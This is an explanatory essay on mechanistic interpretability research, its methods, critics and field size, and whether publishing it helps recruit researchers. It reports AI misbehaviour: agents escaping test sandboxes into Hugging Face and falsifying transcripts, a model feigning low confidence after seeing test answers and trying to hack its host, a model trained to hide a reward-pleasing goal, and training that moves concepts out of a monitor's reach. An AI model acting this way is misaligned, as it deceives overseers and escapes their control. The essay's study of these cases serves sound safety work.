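# Publishing Interpretability Research to Recruit Researchers

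## Interpretability and the ways its research is made public

Interpretability is research that tries to explain how a trained AI model produces its outputs. One branch, mechanistic interpretability, studies a model's internal numbers to find the steps by which it computes an answer. Many people in that branch think the work is important and can succeed, but that too few researchers do it. They publish for the usual scientific reasons and to persuade readers to join them. Whether recruitment is a good reason to publish depends on the nature of the research and on how they release it, which they can do in several quite different ways.

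### Why a network is opaque when every number in it is visible

A neural network is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and simple arithmetic for combining them with an input. A language model turns a prompt into numbers, multiplies and adds them through a series of layers, and produces a score for every word or word fragment that could come next. The intermediate results are called activations. Anyone who has the model can print out all of these numbers, but Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that researchers don't know what any of them mean. *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, published by the AI company Anthropic in October 2023, similarly said that the company's researchers understood the mathematics of a trained network exactly, but not why it led to the behaviour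 they saw.

The difficulty comes from how developers make these systems. A programmer writes the lines that a video game character speaks, but nobody writes the corresponding instructions in a language model. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei repeats a saying of his Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, that such systems "are grown more than they are built". Developers choose the architecture, the data and the training procedure. The procedure then repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters to improve performance, and nothing in it favours an arrangement that a person could follow. Nanda compares the resulting model to a product of evolution, and interpretability research to biology.

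Individual neurons, the units in a network that each output a single number, turned out to be less helpful to study than early researchers hoped. Anthropic described one neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them.

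*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), sets a practical standard for understanding a neural network: knowledge of its mechanisms should let people predict its behaviour, even on new inputs, or control or improve it. Earlier interpretability researchers mostly tried to explain single decisions or built models simple enough to need no explaining, whereas mechanistic researchers study how a model solves a whole class of problems. In the usual procedure, which the review divides into three steps, researchers break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis.

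### Features, circuits and sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers look for parts of a model called features. A feature is a pattern of activity, usually across many neurons, that corresponds to a property of the input or to a concept, such as Hebrew text or the state of Texas. This definition is less precise than it sounds, as the researchers who use it acknowledge.

A sparse autoencoder is a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, few of which are active at once. It is itself a small neural network, which researchers train on the activations of a larger one. Let x be the list of activations at some point in the model. The autoencoder computes a much longer list,

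f = g(W(x − b) + c),

in which each entry gives the strength of one candidate feature, and g is a function that typically sets negative values to zero. It then tries to rebuild the original activations from the features alone, as x̂ = Df + b. Training adjusts W, D, b and c so as to keep two quantities small together: the error |x − x̂|², and a penalty that grows with the activity in f. The penalty makes the list sparse, and the hope is that a sparse list will be a readable one.

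In Anthropic's 2023 experiment, this method split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, with separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and nutrition statements. The company later extracted over 30 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model, though Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. The method also loses some information. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test on OpenAI's GPT-4 in which researchers replaced the model's activations with the output of an autoencoder with 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

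A circuit is a group of connected features or components that carries out an identifiable step of computation. Amodei's example is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A model that answers "Austin" might have memorised the sentence or worked out the state first and then the capital. In Amodei's account, one circuit leads from a "Dallas" feature to a "Texas" feature, and another leads from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin".

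This account comes from an experiment in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, using a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a cross-layer transcoder. It learns to imitate what the model's neurons do to their input instead of copying their activity. The researchers traced which features raised the activity of which others, then tested the links by changing features directly. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. It answered "Sacramento" when they suppressed "Texas" and switched on the features for California. This is good evidence for a real intermediate step, although they also found a shortcut alongside it. The Dallas prompt is one of their successes, and the method gave them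 satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The result also holds in another company's model. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same chain in Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download, study and modify). They studied individual neurons, without an autoencoder. An automatic search found 257 neurons that mattered for the answer, and they picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. The 23 fell into six groups that matched those of Lindsey and colleagues, and suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states.

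Arora and colleagues also use a stricter test of a proposed circuit. They fix everything outside the circuit at average values and measure how much of the behaviour survives, which they call faithfulness. Then they fix the circuit itself instead and measure again. With a perfect circuit, all of the behaviour would survive the first step and none would survive the second. About 200 neurons came close to that for the choice between singular and plural verbs.

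### Who does the work

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have interpretability teams. Start-ups also work in the field, and one of them, Goodfire, is prominent enough that OpenAI held talks in 2026 about acquiring or partnering with it, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Nonprofits such as Transluce and EleutherAI do similar research, as do university groups and independent researchers. These groups overlap a good deal. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* had 29 authors, including staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Goodfire, academics from MIT, Harvard, Tel Aviv and Melbourne, and a member of MATS, a programme in which newcomers to AI safety research work full time for some months under an experienced mentor. In a 2025 interview with Nanda, the 80,000 Hours host Rob Wiblin said potentially hundreds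 of people were working in mechanistic interpretability, up from perhaps a handful five years earlier.

### What publishing covers

Researchers show most results to others before publishing them. Arora and colleagues thank six people for comments on an earlier draft, including Samuel Marks of Anthropic, whose benchmark they had built on. Readers outside Anthropic also saw Amodei's essay before it came out. Private drafts get expert criticism but reach only the readers their authors choose.

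Researchers conventionally make a paper public first as a preprint, a manuscript they put online without waiting for peer review, in which other researchers assess a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. Sharkey and colleagues released their review as a preprint in January 2025 and published it in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* that September. Arora and colleagues' paper was online in January 2026 and later appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul.

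Much interpretability research is published less formally, on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, discussion sites where AI safety researchers post results and debate them in the comments. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), a forum post by Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues, explained the Google DeepMind team's decision to give up its goal of fully reverse-engineering models and turn to more immediate problems. Laboratories also post work on the forums that they have already released elsewhere. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Olah clarified what it means to say that a model predicts the next word.

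Anthropic's own outlet is the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website that carries long papers with interactive diagrams, including the Dallas study and its companion paper on method, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). The site also carries short notes under the title *Circuits Updates*. The team asks readers to treat the results in these notes as they would a colleague's preliminary experiments, described for a few minutes at a lab meeting, "rather than a mature paper". Some notes report work that the team expects to publish more fully, while others make small points that would probably never become a paper.

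Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for April 2025 is a fair example of the mixture, with research notes and a recruiting notice on a single page. One note describes a failed jailbreak, a prompt meant to get round a model's refusals, which spelled out "B O M B" letter by letter. Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey found that the spelling made the model more likely to refuse, even when the question was a harmless one about detecting bombs, but they said their method did not explain why. A second note concerns features that are active unusually often. In early May the team added a short discussion of related work by others, which Nanda had pointed out. A third note gives advice to engineers and academics who want to enter the field, and ends with an address for job enquiries.

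Anthropic has also used the site to advertise open positions on the team, in *Circuits Updates* (2024) for April. In December 2026, Lindsey (2026) used it to explain, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, why the team had moved away from the long-term goal of decomposing models completely and towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) for June still opened with the request to read the updates like lab-meeting remarks. That update was about a new kind of sparse autoencoder for summarising whole turns of a conversation.

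Publication can also include releasing the tools used to do the research. Two months after the Dallas study, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free code library for tracing circuits in open-weight models. An accompanying interface on Neuronpedia, a public website, lets users produce and explore diagrams of the circuits. Two participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme wrote the library. The company included some diagrams it had not yet analysed and invited outsiders to study them. A workshop paper, *Circuit-Tracer* (2025), later documented the library and reported tests on models of up to 14 billion parameters.

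Such code is of limited use without a model to run it on. Anthropic does not release Claude's parameters, so outside readers can study what Lindsey and colleagues wrote about Claude 3.5 Haiku but cannot repeat the experiment. They can repeat experiments on Llama or Google's Gemma models, whose parameters are public. Researchers may also release the parameters of their analysis tools, so others do not have to train their own.

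Researchers can publish a single result in several of these forms at once. In October 2026, in *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey described an improved "lens", a tool that shows which concepts are active in a model partway through its computation. Their note on Anthropic's site was a few paragraphs long. They published the full account on LessWrong and released the code, the trained lenses and an interactive demonstration alongside it.

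A dispute in late 2026 shows how quickly research can move through informal routes. In October, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he called an informal research essay. He argued that most neurons are understandable and that researchers can study them directly without first untangling the network. On 10 November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on Goodfire's website. On 23 November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reported on an Anthropic blog, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Five days later, a pseudonymous LessWrong user, inneratom-ai (2026), published *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which tested one part of Goodfire's case on 23 open models.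 Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each word fragment, but a larger number of neurons. The exchange took less than two months, about a quarter of the time *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* took to go from preprint to journal.

### The case for publishing in order to recruit

Those who want to publish interpretability research so as to bring in researchers rely, openly or not, on five claims:

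1. The work matters. Knowing how AI models produce their outputs would make a real difference to how safely people can build and use them.
2. It can succeed. Researchers can learn enough about these models, and soon enough, for the knowledge to be of use.
3. More people would help. Progress depends at least partly on how many researchers there are, and not only on time, computing power or access to the best models.
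4. Publication brings them. Some readers take up the work who would not have done so otherwise.
5. The gain exceeds the harm. Whatever the new researchers contribute, together with the other benefits of openness, is worth more than the help that publication gives to people who would use the findings to build more powerful systems faster, or to misuse existing ones.

Amodei's essay asserts the first three almost word for word. It describes a race between interpretability and the growing power of models, bets on a reliable method of diagnosis within five to ten years, and calls for many more academic and independent researchers. It also tries to make the fourth come true by telling readers that this is an ideal time to join and mentioning vacancies at Anthropic.

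The argument for recruiting by publication needs all five claims. Someone who doubts that papers attract researchers may still want papers published for a different reason, such as letting others check them. The last two claims also depend on how the research is released, because a job notice, a forum post and a code library reach different people and give them different things.

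## Why interpretability is said to be important and achievable

The case for recruiting researchers begins with two claims, that interpretability matters and that it can succeed. These are hard to judge separately because how much researchers need to understand depends on what they want to do with the knowledge. A complete account of a model may be out of reach, but some purposes may not require one.

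### Four uses for an understanding of models

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) gives an early list of uses for interpretability. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means a system that matches people across most intellectual work. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, wrote down Olah's views as he understood them after long discussions with Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time. He listed four uses, in Olah's order of importance.

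The first proposed use of interpretability was auditing. Before releasing a model, its developers would inspect what it had learned, and if they found something dangerous they would discard it and train another. Olah's team measured its progress with an "auditing game". One researcher altered an image-recognition network, perhaps so that it labelled any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher then had to identify the alteration using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. The team wanted tools that would find such faults reliably. Hubinger added the important condition that the model is not actively deceiving the tools.

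Olah also thought interpretability could help developers design models deliberately. Developers mostly improve models by trying many changes and keeping the ones that raise test scores. If they knew why a model worked, they could use that knowledge to design the next one and would have a better idea of where it might fail. Olah also hoped for a change in attitudes. People who have only seen bridges made from piles of wood may not realise what could go wrong with a bigger one, but once engineers have analysed one bridge properly, building another without an analysis looks alarming. He accepted that understanding models better would probably speed up capabilities too.

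The third use was feedback on a model's reasoning. Training normally rewards a model for its output. With good enough tools, developers could also reward it for reaching the output in the right way, much as teachers ask students to show their working. But training could instead produce a model that passes the tool's checks without reasoning in the right way. Scott Alexander's *The Story So Far*, a 2026 guide to the field for general readers on Astral Codex Ten, explains how this could happen. Suppose researchers find the pattern of activity that represents dishonesty and penalise it during training. If dishonesty still earns the model reward on its tasks, training will tend to shift the concept into another pattern that the penalty does not cover. Developers who train against a tool may therefore make it useless for auditing.

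Olah's last use for interpretability was to learn from a model without letting it act. Developers would train a model to predict a large body of data, then look inside it to find what it had learned, and people would decide what to do with the knowledge. Olah called a model used this way a microscope. As an example, he contrasted Google Translate, which produces translations, with an imaginary interface to all the linguistic knowledge inside it. He doubted that microscopes could compete with agents, AI systems that take actions themselves, and put most of his hopes in the other uses.

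These uses require very different levels of understanding. A microscope is of little use unless people can read most of the knowledge in the model, and deliberate design requires a fairly deep theory. An auditor can do well with an incomplete tool that happens to reveal the right fault, but needs much more to declare a model safe.

### The race with model intelligence

Amodei's argument for urgency is mainly about auditing. Developers can look for deception by testing how a model behaves, but a deceptive model might behave well in the tests. Amodei compares this to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. He also thinks that the models' opacity has held back the debate about risk. In April 2025 researchers could make models lie in artificial experiments, but had no solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in real use. Some people found the theoretical arguments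 convincing and others laughable, and Amodei sympathised with both. He thought that looking inside the models might settle the debate.

He also says developers might be able to block jailbreaks systematically if they could see what dangerous knowledge a model has. They now find jailbreaks one at a time, by trial and error. He adds that the law requires an explanation for some mortgage decisions, so lenders cannot use opaque models for them.

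The race comes from Amodei's forecast that systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. He considered it basically unacceptable for people to know nothing about how such systems worked. He thought partial progress would still help, since each advance makes it somewhat easier to diagnose problems. Recruiting more researchers could therefore be useful even if the field never finishes its task. He also supported controls on chip exports to China, partly because a lead of a year or two would give democracies time for interpretability to mature.

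Anthropic set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei was willing to bet on a much longer timeline of five to ten years, but that bet was about diagnosing very advanced models.

The field does not seem to have reached that goal by late 2026. That summer, Anthropic published outside reviews of one of its newest tools in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Nanda, one of the reviewers, did not expect the tool to reliably flag everything important, and added that basically no existing interpretability technique does. In December, Lindsey still said that researchers urgently needed to improve, evaluate and deploy the monitoring of models' internals.

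Lindsey's reasons for urgency make the first claim stronger than it was in 2025. Developers depend heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem, but that text is becoming less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so some of the evidence that Amodei lacked now exists. Investigators of these cases want to know what led a model to act as it did, and they may not be able to learn this from the model's own account.

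One of the best-known incidents is awkward for both sides of the debate over interpretability. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke out of their isolated environments and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The blogger James Henry (2026) reviewed the public reports in *Unread, Not Unreadable*. The outside investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, worked from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board, and could not question the main model afterwards. The agents had looked for ways to falsify those transcripts, and METR found small successful falsifications in roughly 7% of the ones it evaluated. Henry found no mention of interpretability in METR's 91 pages or OpenAI's 51.

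Henry takes this as an argument for reading models' internals, and the false transcripts support him. But OpenAI said that its current system for monitoring the chain of thought would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. If that is right, a simpler method would have been enough. Interpretability is most valuable where simpler methods fail. The Hugging Face incident was probably not such a case, but scheming by a future model that writes nothing down would be.

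### Grounds for thinking it can be done

Hubinger reports that Olah thought people could understand a large network thoroughly, which many in AI safety doubted in 2019. Olah's reason was that networks seemed to learn meaningful features. A compiler turns a programmer's readable code into instructions for a machine, and he thought of interpretability as the reverse, turning a network back into readable code. That code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system, but people willing to put in the effort could understand it.

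Olah also had a theory about how a model's size affects how easy it is to interpret. Very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat larger ones are harder, he thought, because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and learn muddled versions instead. As models improve further, their concepts become clearer, until at about human level they start to become alien to people. If Olah was right, interpretability should work fairly well up to the arrival of AGI, though perhaps not far beyond it.

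The early evidence came from image models, where Olah's group found neurons that detected cars and traced how they responded to wheel detectors active lower in the picture. In language models, researchers could also change a feature and watch the effect. Amodei recalls that when Anthropic turned up the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in one of its models, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

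Some of the strongest recent evidence comes from the tool that Nanda was reviewing, the Jacobian lens. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in 2026. Let h be the activations at a middle layer of a language model, and z the activations at the last layer, from which the model computes its scores for possible next words. The researchers measure how a tiny change in h would alter z, both at that word and at later ones, and average this over many texts to obtain a table of numbers, J. To read a new text, they compute

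s = U · norm(Jh),

where norm is the model's usual rescaling step and U is its own table for turning final activations into word scores. A high score in s marks a word that the model is disposed to say, even if it never does. The averaging removes links that hold only in one context. In a British account of the Napoleonic Wars, "enemy" makes "France" more likely, but in most texts it does not.

Gurnee and colleagues then changed one of the concepts they had read with the lens. As the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache describe in their commentary, the researchers replaced the active concept "Spanish" with "French" in a model that was reading a Spanish passage. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered "French", and when asked for the country's currency before the euro, it gave the franc instead of the peseta. But it kept writing in Spanish. The model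 used this concept of the passage's language for deliberate reasoning but not for routine prediction of the next word.

Nanda found this persuasive and, with two junior researchers, reproduced the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, though several effects were weaker there. On questions that need an unspoken intermediate fact, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate fact, so that test did not clearly separate the two. The concepts the lens can find account for less than a tenth of the variation in activity at any layer, and it misses concepts that no single word or word fragment expresses. Anthropic's October update made the lens's readings more reliable, mostly by leaving noisier data out of the average, but did not extend it beyond single words.

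### A search for a hidden goal

Finding meaningful parts in a model does not prove that anyone can use them to find a fault in it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published in March 2025 by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, is the best-known attempt to test whether people can. It is in effect Olah's auditing game played with a language model.

Marks and colleagues gave a model a concealed goal. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second AI system that scores answers, and reward models have flaws. The researchers trained their model on invented documents describing 52 such flaws, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit many of them. The model also began to exploit flaws they had left out of this second stage, which suggests that it had acquired a general aim of pleasing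 reward models rather than just a set of habits. The researchers then trained it not to admit this aim.

Four teams who knew nothing of this had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three had access to the model's parameters and training data, and all three succeeded. They searched the features of a sparse autoencoder, questioned the model in unusual ways and looked through the training data. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, failed.

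Amodei presents the exercise as practical experience with interpretability, and notes that some of the successful teams used the tools productively. The exercise is weaker evidence that the tools were necessary, because the losing team lacked the training data as well as the parameters, and the data contained documents that described the flaws outright. A developer auditing its own model would also have the training data, but that data would not describe the model's flaws so plainly.

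Planted faults may also be easier to see than natural ones. Gurnee and colleagues tried the Jacobian lens on a model that had, too, learned to please reward models, and it revealed telling words that an auditor might not have thought to look for. Nanda was very impressed, since the original problem had taken many researchers a while. But he warned that training a model on a narrow fault can distort its internals, so that the fault is present in its activity almost all the time.

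Anthropic used several interpretability tools to examine faults that nobody had planted in Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. In one case that Astral Codex Ten discusses, the model came across the answers to a test, then gave a correct answer but claimed low confidence in it. Researchers used a second AI system, trained to describe the first one's activations in English, and its description included the idea that high confidence would look suspicious. An auditor would want to know this, but such a system's descriptions can be guesses, so an investigator needs other evidence to confirm them.

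Another case shows that acting on a diagnosis can backfire. The model sometimes tried to hack the computer it was running on to get more permissions, and features for security risks and unsafe code were active during these attempts. When the researchers suppressed those features to stop this, the model became more aggressive, apparently because the features had helped restrain it.

### Critics, and Nanda's change of view

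By then many interpretability researchers had lowered their expectations. The sparse autoencoder results of 2023 had excited them, but over the next two years the method disappointed on larger models. According to Astral Codex Ten, different teams got different features from the same model, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" could be active on vaguely awe-inspiring text or on text with no apparent connection to God. When researchers tried the method on practical tasks such as lie detection, it generally did no better than simpler methods.

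Nanda was one of those who changed their minds. In September 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that the ambition to fully understand models had not worked out. He now thought interpretability was likely to be moderately useful but unlikely to solve AI safety outright. Three months later the team he leads at Google DeepMind announced its change of direction. Nanda, Smith and colleagues proposed to work directly on obstacles to a safe transition to AGI, to choose those where interpretability researchers have an advantage, and to measure progress by experiment. They thought most existing techniques struggled with the behaviour that matters most today, that of large models acting over long periods in complicated settings.

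In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, published on LessWrong in August 2023, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie went through the proposed uses of interpretability one by one and found nearly all of them weak. Segerie thought that auditing a model for deception was out of reach, that other kinds of safety work would usually achieve the same ends more easily, and that even a complete solution to interpretability would leave people in danger.

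Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott made a more general objection in May 2025, in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They compare large models to other complex systems, such as the weather and the brain, whose behaviour no one can derive from a short description of the parts. They argue that an account of a model brief enough for a person to grasp would probably leave out too much to be accurate. They would rather start with patterns across many neurons that correlate with properties such as honesty, and study smaller parts only when necessary.

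Their proposal is also interpretability in the broad sense, but they reject the assumption that researchers must identify the small parts first. Nanda's later position is fairly close to theirs. The Jacobian lens is somewhat useful to an auditor even though it reveals little about how a model computes the concepts it finds.

The evidence itself also has a problem. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, recall a neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis, deliberately run without correcting for the large number of comparisons, found brain activity related to the people's emotions. Similarly, several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders and some causal tests, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, which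 have learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, state how uncertain it is, and test it against specific alternatives. Their criticism leaves open whether networks are understandable, but it is a reason to discount explanations whose main support is that they look sensible.

In August 2025, Christopher Potts, an interpretability researcher at Stanford, replied to the wider scepticism. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) answers six objections he often hears. One is that networks are too complex to explain. Potts responds that they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, which ought to make them easier to study than living things, and biologists have not given up. This is a good reason to try, but Hendrycks and Hiscott could accept this argument and still doubt that the explanation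 would be short enough to use.

Potts is more convincing when he argues that the research has produced results. Critics sometimes cite the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", that simple methods given more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Potts responds with the example of how language models keep track of word order. The original method failed on very long texts, and more computing power alone would not have fixed this. Researchers studied how models represented position and found methods that scaled better. He also describes how the discovery of induction heads, a kind of circuit, led to better designs for a rival type of language model. But both examples are about making models more capable, so they do little to support a case that rests on safety.

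Potts largely agrees with the critics about safety. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. People noticed this from its behaviour, worked out the causes by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing its post-training and system prompt. As far as the public knows, no study of circuits or activations played a part. Potts says he still has no success story. If his livelihood depended on judging the risk from a model, he would rely on large teams trying to provoke bad behaviour, and invest in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail. He would like to recruit more of his most talented colleagues, and thinks the field would have a better chance of attracting them if it relied less on the promise of safety benefits.

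Anthropic's later work on Mythos Preview partly provides the success story that Potts was missing, and it is more informative than anything publicly known about the sycophancy case. But the interpretability tools mostly helped to explain behaviour that researchers had already observed, which falls well short of the goal for 2027.

### What the neuron findings of 2026 change

Much of the pessimism came from the belief that superposition mixes concepts together in networks so thoroughly that researchers may never be sure they have separated them correctly. In his October essay, Cammarata called that belief mostly mistaken.

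In 2019 Cammarata and Olah found what became the standard example of superposition, a car feature in an image model that seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network had stored the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says no later neuron recovers it. He also retrained the model with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. This made 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, where previously almost none had been. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. In the smaller ones a single neuron covered many kinds of car, while in the larger ones different neurons covered different kinds. These results support Olah's general optimism, but they do not fit his theory that small models have muddled concepts because they lack room.

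Cammarata thinks neurons in language models often look muddled because they develop by extending what they already detect. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open model, have one main job, if positive and negative activity count separately, and that roughly another 7% have two related jobs. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Better tools account for part of the difference, and the figures depend on what counts as a single job and whether weak activity is included. Cammarata calls the whole argument a working hypothesis.

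Tigges and colleagues tested it more formally on another Qwen model. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of individual neurons. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This partly addresses the worry about dead salmon, because a description that allows predictions is better evidence than one that merely sounds right. However, some neurons had several unrelated functions.

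Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. A list of the texts that activate it would look incoherent, even though its effect is simple. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts involve many neurons, but these generally represent concepts related to the fact.

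If these results hold, researchers can skip a difficult and doubtful step, and the parts of a model are easier to identify than most of the field believed a year earlier. Researchers still have to work out how the many parts combine. When inneratom-ai allowed the same 2.9% rise in error for each model in Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest needed about twenty times as many neurons for each word fragment. Automated research may cope with that many, but a person trying to read the whole model would not.

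The practical results so far are mixed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tried using neurons for safety work on open-weight models. Neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviour that researchers had trained into a model. They detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The most useful finding was that most of the tested methods of "unlearning", training that is supposed to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, appeared to hide knowledge about cyberattacks instead of removing it. A developer who looked only at the model's test answers could easily have thought the knowledge was gone.

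*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, by the pseudonymous LessWrong user testingthewaters (2026), compares Goodfire's findings with the original reasons for mechanistic interpretability. Researchers took it up because models can behave in new and harmful ways in situations nobody anticipated, and they hoped to explain and even predict such behaviour. A neuron's description may be accurate on almost all ordinary text and still fail on the rare input that leads to disaster. It is also unclear how far the findings apply to the leading companies' models, whose designs are not public.

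## Whether the field is short of researchers

Even if interpretability is important and can succeed, it may already have about as many researchers as it can use. Amodei thinks it needs many more, while Nanda thinks it attracts too many people compared with other work on AI safety. They disagree less than they appear to, but seeing why requires a rough idea of the field's size and of what an additional person contributes.

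### Counts of people and papers

In July 2025 Nanda told Wiblin that mechanistic interpretability had fairly recently grown to "a couple of hundred people". Wiblin similarly estimated that the field had grown from a handful of people to potentially hundreds in five years. Both figures are impressions, and neither man said whether he was counting students who write a single paper.

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2025, gives a more detailed headcount. It lists 70 technical AI safety organisations and uses their websites to estimate how many full-time-equivalent staff each had. The 68 still active had an estimated 620 in total. The estimates for the ten labelled "interpretability" add up to 122: 40 at Anthropic, 29 at Goodfire, 15 at Transluce, 12 in David Bau's university group and 26 at six smaller organisations.

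The 122 leaves out the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, because each organisation gets only one label and the author put those two in other categories. It also leaves out independent researchers and most academics. One commenter, who works on technical safety at a university, objected that the post counts only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, and the author agreed. The author also estimated that the total staff of technical safety organisations had grown by about 21% a year since 2010, which means doubling in a little over three and a half years.

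Counts of papers have risen much faster, but they vary greatly with the definition. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that a database search for the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" found 3 publications from 2022, 9 from 2023 and 23 from 2024. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts 100 papers on the topic at three venues in 2025, 3.7 times as many as the year before, and suggests there could be 300 to 500 a year by 2027. *Mechanist* (2026), which describes an AI system for interpretability research, draws on a collection of about 13,000 studies. The exact-phrase search misses work described in other terms, which the larger collection can include because it takes in papers and blog posts that fit a broad classification.

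Part of the growth comes from a change of name. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 27-author survey of the field, that separate groups in language and image research were studying the insides of networks before they came together under the term "mechanistic interpretability". They think some work from the 1980s and 1990s would belong to the field by today's standards. A researcher who did the same kind of work in 2019 and 2025 might therefore appear only in the later count.

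The number of papers can grow because there are more authors or because each author writes more. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) separates the two for computer science as a whole by splitting the credit for each paper equally among its authors, and finds that nearly all the growth between 2010 and 2025 came from the number of authors. If interpretability is similar, its extra papers do reflect extra people. However, many computer scientists publish only briefly, so a field cannot rely on them for long.

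Workshop attendance gives a rough idea of how many people are interested. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* that over 600 people attended the 2025 workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, though attending a workshop is a much weaker commitment than taking a job. The number of submissions is also a poor measure of new research, because the 2026 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop welcomed unfinished work and papers that another conference had already accepted or was still reviewing.

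A reasonable guess is that by the end of 2025 a few hundred people spent most of their time on interpretability and a larger number sometimes published on it. That is far more than in 2020, but still a tiny fraction of the people who work on AI.

### What one more researcher adds

One recruit usually matters more in a small field than in a large one, because the first researchers can take the most promising problems and those who come later find them taken, or repeat work that others have done. A simple way to express this is to assume that progress grows with the logarithm of the number of researchers, n:

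P(n) = k ln n.

The nth researcher to join the field then adds k ln(n/(n − 1)), or about k/n, where k is the progress that comes from making the field about 2.7 times as large. The hundredth researcher adds about 1% of k, and the thousandth adds about 0.1%.

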